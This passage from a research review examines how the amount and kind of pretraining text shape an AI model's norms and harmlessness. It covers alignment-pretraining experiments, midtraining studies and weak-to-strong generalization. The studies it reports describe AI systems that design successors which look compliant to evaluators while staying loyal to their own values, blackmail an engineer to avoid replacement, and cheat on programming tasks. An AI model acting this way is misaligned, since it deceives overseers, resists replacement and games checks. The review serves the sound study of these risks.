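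The direct evidence that training counts affect cultural knowledge is therefore about food, clothing and other named things. For norms, researchers have inferred an effect from the prominence or wealth of countries, and in the test on 90 societies most of that pattern disappeared after adjustment. No study described here counted the training passages that express a norm to check whether models know it better when there are more. Such a study could take its norms from CultureLens and search the Olmo 3 corpus, which is public. Finding the passages would be difficult, because a story can show that a guest expects the present to stay wrapped without stating a rule. A language model would probably have to read the candidates, as one did when Gu, Jedidi and Lin checked which documents answered trivia questions.

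## Writing about AI in the training data and how an assistant behaves

Researchers can control how much text a model gets about one subject, such as the behaviour of AI systems, instead of counting the passages that express a norm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on corpora with different amounts and kinds of writing about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it choices between acceptable and harmful actions. This is the closest controlled test so far of whether the frequency of a kind of text changes how an assistant behaves.

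An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The internet contains many descriptions of such systems, from films about murderous computers to research papers on AI risk. A model trained on this text might learn to predict bad behaviour from an AI, and then produce it when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

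### Four models and 4,174 questions

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test's format.

The first model trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers filtered out writing about AI by dropping any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "LLM" or "HAL 9000", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth models trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

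Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts about AI safety. In one question, the AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' official specification, or it can choose the misaligned option, a successor that appears to evaluators to follow the specification but is loyal to the AI's own values.

For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes either the good or the bad choice. They included news articles, research papers and film plots, and there were about 2,800 of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents. The researchers asked every question in four formats and with the options in both orders. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

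| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, and so would always picking the first option, because each question appeared in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so its 45% may partly reflect weak preferences rather than a learned expectation that AI systems behave badly.

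The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable articles about AI, and it flagged many technical documents for terms such as "machine learning", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative portrayals. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the ordinary one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave.

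### Why good examples had more effect than bad ones

Good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the covered questions and 34 on the held-out ones. The same amount of bad examples raised the rate by 6 points on the covered questions and did not raise it on the held-out ones.

One possible reason is the balance of the existing text. When the researchers labelled a sample of documents to test their filter, they found only rare cases of natural text about well-behaved AI. Suppose a corpus has 2 million passages about bad AI systems and 100,000 about good ones, so 5% are good. Adding 7 million good examples raises that share to 78%, while adding 7 million bad ones lowers it only to 1%. A model that matched the proportions in its training text would change far more when good examples were added. But such a model would also have chosen the misaligned action about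 95% of the time before any additions, whereas the ordinary model chose it 45% of the time. The ordinary model's choices must also depend on other things, such as text about how people behave.

The content of the documents may matter too. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the misaligned action and rejects it for stated reasons. The filtered model's training data mostly lacks examples that describe the temptation together with an argument against it.

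Neither explanation accounts for all the results, because bad examples had a large effect when they were added late. A model trained on them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action 67% of the time on the covered questions and 60% on the held-out ones. The model trained on them throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no error in their set-up that would explain this drop. Without it, the asymmetry between good and bad examples would have been smaller.

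### What survived post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). They also trained versions that received synthetic documents only late. Some received them during midtraining, the last 9% of base training. Others received them after base training, in an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic. Both kinds trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received them throughout.

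The table covers the questions with matching documents. The last column gives results with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
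| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

With the instruction, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model with good examples throughout, so identical post-training did not erase the difference. Without the instruction, post-training made all the models with good examples worse, some slightly and others considerably. Tice and colleagues suggest the cause was a mismatch between their synthetic documents, which were about deception and the pursuit of power, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about users who ask for something dangerous or offensive.

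Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. The researchers compare this with the finding that toxic text can make a model easier to correct later. But the models that received bad examples late ended up worse than the ordinary one, so including such examples isn't enough to produce the benefit.

The late versions allow a rough test of frequency. The models with documents throughout also received the full midtraining dose, so they differ from the midtraining-only models mainly in having received an additional ten times that amount beforehand. The extra bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training, without the instruction, by 18 points, and the extra good examples lowered it by 11. If more examples simply produced more imitation, the bad ones should have raised the rate. Early text about these situations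 seems to have helped whether the AI in it behaved well or badly.

That comparison uses one training run per model, and adding the documents also changed the order of the other text. The researchers could not afford to repeat the runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Still, the 18-point gap is large, and it is hard to explain if models simply copy whichever kind of AI appears more often.

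Late insertion is cheaper because developers can add documents to an existing base model. It had the largest effect on the base models, but after post-training it no longer had an advantage over including good examples throughout training. Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented facts may partly explain this, because models lost some of what they gained from a passage as they trained on other text. A test immediately after the last synthetic document would measure the effect near its peak.

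### Does the test measure conduct?

The covered questions are an easy test, because the models had trained on thousands of documents about nearly the same situations. The held-out questions are a fairer test, and the good examples worked about as well on them. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same style and about the same kinds of risk, so a trained model could carry over a general habit of picking the cooperative option.

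Every question also gave the model only two answers to choose from. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer 99% of the time when Tice and colleagues asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would, and less than 1% of the time when they instructed it to be helpful, honest and harmless. It could evidently identify the misaligned answer and choose to fit the role. For a small model, the test mostly measures which answer it predicts an AI assistant would choose. The test doesn't show what the model would do over a long task with real tools, which a model of this size could not carry out.

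Three further tests suggest that the effect was fairly narrow:

- Good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy in the base model but barely changed broader traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the differences in personality.
- Fiction about kind AI systems, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than the targeted documents, although there was more of it, at 881 million tokens.
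- When the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Good examples in pretraining gave no consistent protection.

After training on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models made misaligned choices about as often as before.

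Given the same instruction, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the covered questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%, though neither was trained on any of the synthetic documents. These models had far more training, and they differ in too many ways to tell which part of that training helped. But their scores show that a developer does not need this kind of document to reach the level achieved with the good examples.

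The study's main limitation here is that it doesn't measure how scores change across a range of document frequencies. It compares models trained with no synthetic documents to models trained with about 1%, and the late versions change the timing as well as the amount. Measuring the effect of frequency would require models trained on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 documents per question, all spread through training in the same way. The scores reached roughly their final level early in midtraining, which suggests that fewer documents might have worked as well. Besides their number, the good examples differ from ordinary text about AI in being dense, written for the situations in the test, and full of reasons.

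### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests whether the result extends to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents with good examples and another on 230,000 with bad examples. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, without safety training, which could have hidden the differences.

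On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the first study, and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often.

The order mostly disappeared in tests with open-ended conversations. These included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deceptive replies, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples did about equally well on all but two of the tests. The copy with good examples behaved better in the blackmail scenario, and the copy with bad examples behaved better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both matched or beat the copy with no added documents. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly in tests where the model worked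 as an agent, including programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment failures more salient, so that the model learned good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning, whichever kind of document it had seen. This fits the pattern in the smaller models, where extra early documents of either kind helped. Alternatively, the documents may have made the model better at noticing tests, perhaps without changing how it behaves otherwise. The experiment also used only about 340 million tokens, all of them late in training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of such text throughout pretraining.

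### Examples that include reasons

Anthropic has reported more success. In its blackmail test, a fictional company plans to wipe an AI system, which discovers from emails that the engineer in charge is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's assistant should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

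This conflicts with the poor results from fiction in the earlier study. The Anthropic stories described the character's reasoning and inner life at length, and the models were much more capable, so either difference could explain the conflict.

Kutasov and colleagues believe the model probably learned to expect such behaviour from science fiction. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic publicly named internet text that portrays AI as evil as the likely original source. The evidence is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as would be expected if it were relying on general ideas about AI. Stories about good AI also improved behaviour. But nobody removed the science fiction and retrained the model, and a remedy can work without reversing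 the original cause.

The team's experiments with chat transcripts are the clearest evidence that content matters apart from quantity. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical, and misaligned behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the replies so that the assistant more often explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted well in both sets of transcripts, so the number of good actions cannot explain the difference.

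Training documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical data. The models could end up with different values depending on the specification discussed. Counting the good actions in the fine-tuning data would not reveal this difference.

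### How the amount and timing matter

The closest evidence to a frequency curve comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which uses an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules, and others on documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both policies lead to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the policies lead to different choices.

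After training on 190 million tokens of the charter documents, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. After training on the same amount of the other set, it picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Across amounts from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, training on more tokens generally strengthened the documents' effect, though only weakly. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect at any amount tested.

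A few contrary examples mattered much more than the amount of text. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. Another model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew. Later training determined whether these models acted on the rules they had learned from the documents.

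Worked examples in the documents also helped. A model with 12 billion parameters followed the charter 22% of the time without charter documents, 37% with 50 million tokens that only described the rules in general terms, and 65% with the same amount of text including worked examples. Most of the results come from one training run per condition, though. The charter is also an arbitrary set of rules about ship crews, whereas a vast amount of other text supports a norm against hurting people, which might make that norm harder to override.

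Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied when models saw text written in an assistant's voice while keeping the amount fixed. They inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the document in light of a written set of values. One model with 3 billion parameters received these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another received the same comments only at the end. After identical post-training, the first model followed the written values more closely. It also chose the risky action less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, leading the second model by 19 points. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the lead was about 4 points.

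The late comments protected at least as well as the early ones against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests). Sam and colleagues also found no single best time to introduce safety material, since the best time depended on the method they used to generate text from the model.

The advantage of early comments on the moral dilemmas depended on post-training in the same style, with replies in which the assistant reflects on its values. Most of that advantage disappeared when Minder and colleagues post-trained the model on the original answers from public datasets instead, even though it had trained on just as many comments.

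## Whether the dependence on frequency extends to harmlessness

Baines and colleagues came close to measuring how conduct changes with the amount of training text, but they used invented rules about ship crews. There seems to be no such curve for harmlessness, meaning an assistant's disposition to avoid causing or helping with harm. The idea that harmlessness depends on frequency rests mainly on an argument from facts:

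1. Language models learn things better when those things appear more often in their pretraining text.
2. Models learn harmlessness from text in the same way as they learn other things.
3. So how well a model acquires harmlessness, or how easily later training draws it out, depends on how often harmlessness appears in that text.

### How well the premises hold

The link between frequency and learning is well established for facts, and some of the evidence is causal. It also holds for at least some rules, such as the choice between "a" and "an", but the evidence on moral norms is indirect.

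Frequency matters most for things that are rare relative to what a model can store. Repetition eventually stops helping. So many texts already condemn violence that doubling their number might make no measurable difference to a large model. But how well a model learns a norm that few texts mention, such as the Indonesian custom of putting a wrapped present aside, could still depend heavily on the number of texts that mention it.

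There is also a good case that models learn about harm as they learn about anything else. Pretraining uses the same small adjustments to teach a model where Dante was born and what people call cruel. The base models that Yu and colleagues tested already had directions for five moral categories.

The dependence on frequency explains how a model acquires the concept of harm better than it explains how a model acquires a disposition to avoid harm. A base model may continue a thriller with a poisoning and a safety leaflet with advice on storing bleach. Both are good predictions, and neither makes the model as a whole harmful or harmless. An assistant behaves more consistently because post-training has taught it to write as one speaker. Pretraining passages about harm are only one influence on how that speaker behaves.

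The conclusion also combines two outcomes, learning what harmlessness requires and acting on it. A model can do the first without the second, just as it can store a fact without being able to recall it. Even if every large model learns what harmlessness requires, pretraining frequency might still affect how much later training a model needs to act on it.

### Four ways to count one norm

The phrase "how often harmlessness appears" can mean several things, even when harmlessness is narrowed to a simple norm such as keeping a friend's secrets. Suppose Tom is ill and has told his friend Leo in confidence, and a corpus contains four kinds of passage about situations like this. The examples and numbers are invented.

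| Kind of passage | Example | Number of passages |
|---|---|---|
| States the norm | If a friend tells you something in confidence, keep it to yourself. | 2,000 |
| Follows it | Mara asked why Tom was off work. Leo told her to ask Tom. | 40,000 |
| Breaks it, with disapproval | Leo told the whole office, and Tom never forgave him. | 30,000 |
| Breaks it, without comment | "Tom's ill, by the way," said Leo, and passed the salt. | 20,000 |

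The support for the norm depends on which passages one counts.

| What to count | For the norm | Against it | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of the norm | 2,000 | 0 | undefined |
| Statements and disapproval | 32,000 | 0 | undefined |
| What people do | 40,000 | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| Everything, with disapproval as support | 72,000 | 20,000 | 3.6 |

The largest count in favour of the norm is 36 times the smallest, and the support ratio can be above or below 1. The passages would also be difficult to find, because a search for "secret" or "confidence" would find only one of the four examples.

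The right count depends on the task. A model judging whether Leo did wrong can learn from statements of the rule and from disapproval, and a story about a ruined friendship may teach it more than the rule alone. If the task is to continue a story about Leo, the model has to predict what friends in stories do. If it only matched the proportions in this corpus, it would have Leo tell the secret five times out of nine. A better predictor would also use the context, and would have Leo keep quiet more often if the story had described him as loyal.

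Texts are also a poor guide to how people behave in life. Stories are more often about betrayed secrets than kept ones, because a kept secret usually leaves little to write about. Newspapers report poisonings but not safe meals. A corpus can therefore overstate how often people break a norm, and a model trained on it can still learn that nearly everyone disapproves when they do.

### How norms differ from facts

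A passage about Petrarch's birthplace does little to teach a model where Dante was born. But a passage about a doctor who won't discuss a patient may well help it learn that friends keep secrets, and so may passages about gossip, promises and other people's diaries. If the same passages help a model learn several norms, as the same documents helped with different slope calculations in the study by Ruis and colleagues, then how well it learns a norm should depend less on how often that norm appears and more on the amount of text about related norms, which is enormous in the case of harm.

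Pretraining text also contains more evidence against norms than against most facts, so the support ratio matters more for norms and the raw count matters less. If a model matched proportions, adding only passages in which friends keep quiet would make Leo more discreet, but increasing every row of the table tenfold would not.

A model can also know a norm without following it, which weakens the link between how often the norm appears in the pretraining data and how the model behaves. More text can even make behavior worse, as the 4chan posts did before the model was steered or trained further.

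The dependence on frequency may be stronger when the norm must apply to the assistant, and not just to people in general. A model could learn from 40,000 passages that loyal friends keep secrets, but it might still have no clear expectation of what an AI system does when Tom tells it about his illness and Leo, who shares the account, asks what they discussed. Perhaps only a few dozen passages describe anything similar. Tice and colleagues found few natural descriptions of well-behaved AI systems of any kind.

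Some of an assistant's norms also differ from the human ones. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification that sets "substantially higher" standards of honesty than many views of human ethics. A model that follows it should almost never lie directly or actively deceive anyone. A friend might protect Tom's secret by inventing a dental appointment, and many readers would approve. An assistant under this specification would have to decline to answer instead. The story would support the norm of keeping secrets but conflict with the assistant's norm of honesty.

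### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Research on weak-to-strong generalization bears on how easily later training draws out what a model has learned. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and ends up outperforming the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

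They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels to show how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), where the gap is between teacher and ceiling, not between common and rare terms:

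PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 75%. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, would have a PGR of zero.

Students from the GPT-4 family nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, including four sets of ethical judgements, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on data for ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer, although this task is the closest to shaping an assistant.

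Burns and colleagues suggest that training a strong model on a weaker model's labels works best when the concept is already "salient" to the strong model, so the labels only need to bring out what it has learned. They leave open how to define salience precisely.

EleutherAI, which repeated the experiments with smaller open models, compares salience to a prior, the probability assigned to an explanation before seeing the evidence. Suppose a weak teacher usually recognises harmful requests but also flags a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Its labels fit the crude rule "mentions killing" better than the rule "would help someone do harm", say by 100 to 1. If pretraining has given the student a prior of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rule about harm, that rule is still 10 times as probable after the labels are taken into account. With twice as many labels of the same kind,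 the evidence for the crude rule grows to 10,000 to 1, which outweighs the prior. This would explain why students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

The replication provides little evidence about ethics, because all the models scored almost perfectly on three of the four sets of ethical judgements. They did equally well on a set of science questions. Scores this high are surprising for a teacher model with only half a billion parameters, and may come from a quirk in the data rather than moral knowledge.

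Frequency could be what makes a concept salient, but Burns and colleagues did not measure frequency. They warn that their results may be too optimistic, because GPT-4's pretraining text probably included many of the tasks in some form. Direct exposure to a task does not seem essential, though. In a test with image models, a student that had never trained on image labels still clearly outperformed its weak teacher.

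Their closest test of exposure used the ChatGPT data. Before giving the strong model any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations, including replies that people had ranked low, without indicating which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. More relevant text therefore made people's preferences easier to draw out. But people or even stronger models may have written some of the replies, which could have given the strong model extra help. The experiment also compared only two conditions, with and without the extra text, and covered preferences in general, not harm.

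Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically how partial knowledge could help. They treat a task as a hidden direction in a high-dimensional space and assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to an s-dimensional subspace. The number of examples the student needs then grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the size of the full space. Narrowing the subspace from 400 dimensions to 100 would reduce that number by a factor of eight. If frequent concepts had smaller subspaces, they would be easier to draw out. However, the theory assumes the prior knowledge instead of deriving it from text, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic data.

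### Harmlessness at hundreds of checkpoints

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure at 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The two tasks were judging which of two replies is more harmless and which is more helpful. The teacher models had about a billion parameters, and each labelled 4,000 examples. The study therefore included a safety trait, but it tested how well models judge replies, not what they write.

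At the earliest checkpoints, the students did not outperform their teachers. Their accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off. For Pythia, this early period covered about the first 15 checkpoints, which are closely spaced and span only about 3% of pretraining. The pattern was broadly the same for both tasks.

Models learned better from the weak labels when their internal representations were clearer. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the accuracy of a linear probe for harmlessness explained 90% of the variation in the Pythia student's accuracy and 56% in OLMo's, while ordinary prediction loss explained only 26% and 35%. On helpfulness, the probe was again the better predictor for Pythia, but the two were about equal for OLMo. Probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise early and then level off, so they would correlate somewhat even if neither affected the other.

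This is good evidence that weak supervision relies on something models learn in pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about frequency, because Yao and colleagues varied how long the models had trained, not how much of the text was about harm. A later checkpoint has trained on more passages about harm, but also on more of everything else.

The plateau doesn't fit a simple dependence on frequency, because passages about harm kept accumulating after the students stopped improving. But Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the teachers' labels. If that is the cause, better labels might show that pretraining continued to help.

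### Harmlessness without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no human labels at all. They gave a base model claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and searched for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

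The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, but cheating on software tests is labeled more harmless than writing correct code. These labels do not formally contradict each other, but each makes the other less likely, so the score is low. A set of labels without contradictions would still have none if every label were reversed, so the search relies on what the base model has already learned about the meaning of "harmless" to choose between the two sets.

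The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on its own labels. Its choices then matched the majority view of four human annotators 68% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model fine-tuned on ordinary human labels. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model scored it about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

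*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for results like these: the pretrained model already contains the information that labels would otherwise supply.

These experiments are the best evidence that harmlessness is easy to elicit from a base model, but they don't isolate it well. The Llama comparisons combined helpfulness with harmlessness, and one of the example requests is for a sudoku puzzle, which has little to do with harm. Claude's pretraining text may also have included many descriptions of AI assistants, so ordinary writing about people might not have been enough to make harmlessness easy to elicit.

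The method did no better than chance on a preference that the researchers had invented, for poems that mention the sun. "Sun" is a common word, and a model can easily tell whether a poem contains it, but nothing connected the sun with the task of choosing the better poem. A concept can therefore be very frequent and still hard to draw out if nothing in the task indicates that it matters. This is less of a problem for harmlessness, because the instructions can name it.

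Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, made small models safer using labels from automated evaluators. These models were safer than ones trained on a human-labelled dataset up to 11 times as large. The researchers had first fine-tuned every model on 15,582 harmful questions and answers to remove earlier safety training. This may have suppressed the earlier training without erasing it, so the quick improvement could come as much from the original post-training as from pretraining.

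Other safety properties may depend little on how often people write about them. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, found that fairness and robustness carried over from weak models to strong ones, especially when both models had extra training for the property, but that privacy did not. Privacy in this study meant not leaking training data, which a model would not learn from text about people keeping secrets.

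### Three positions and what they predict

One possible view is that harmlessness is common in human text and therefore easy to draw out of a model. Another is that the kind an assistant needs is rare, because most of the text is about people. A third is that post-training matters more than how often harmlessness appears in the text. The table lists the results we would expect from two experiments under each view.

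| Position | Add pretraining text about AI systems that avoid harm, with the same post-training | Use far fewer post-training examples of harmlessness, with the same pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Common and easily drawn out | Little change | Little change |
| Rare in the form an assistant needs | Clear improvement | Safe mainly in situations like the examples |
| Post-training matters more | Little lasting change | Clearly less safe |

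The results from Llama and Claude fit the view that harmlessness is easy to elicit, at least for judging replies and in ordinary conversations. The low PGR on ChatGPT's preference data fits it less well. If this view is right, frequency should still matter for obscure norms and in small models, but not for the norm against hurting people in a large model.

The synthetic AI documents are the main evidence that the form of the text matters, because the effect of the good examples persisted after post-training. But documents about badly behaved AI systems sometimes seemed to help too. If any text about these situations helps, the support ratio is the wrong measure.

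The argument for post-training is that it can easily override earlier learning, as a few contrary examples did with the charter for ship crews. However, experiments by Sam and colleagues suggest that post-training doesn't make pretraining irrelevant. They gave four models the same post-training, which included safety examples, and the models still differed in how often they complied with harmful requests. The differences were clearest after another round of training on unrelated school mathematics.

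Models trained on more safety text were not always safer after the mathematics training. Under ordinary sampling, the safest model first received the safety text 20% of the way through pretraining. It was safer than the model that received the text from the start and so trained on the most of it.
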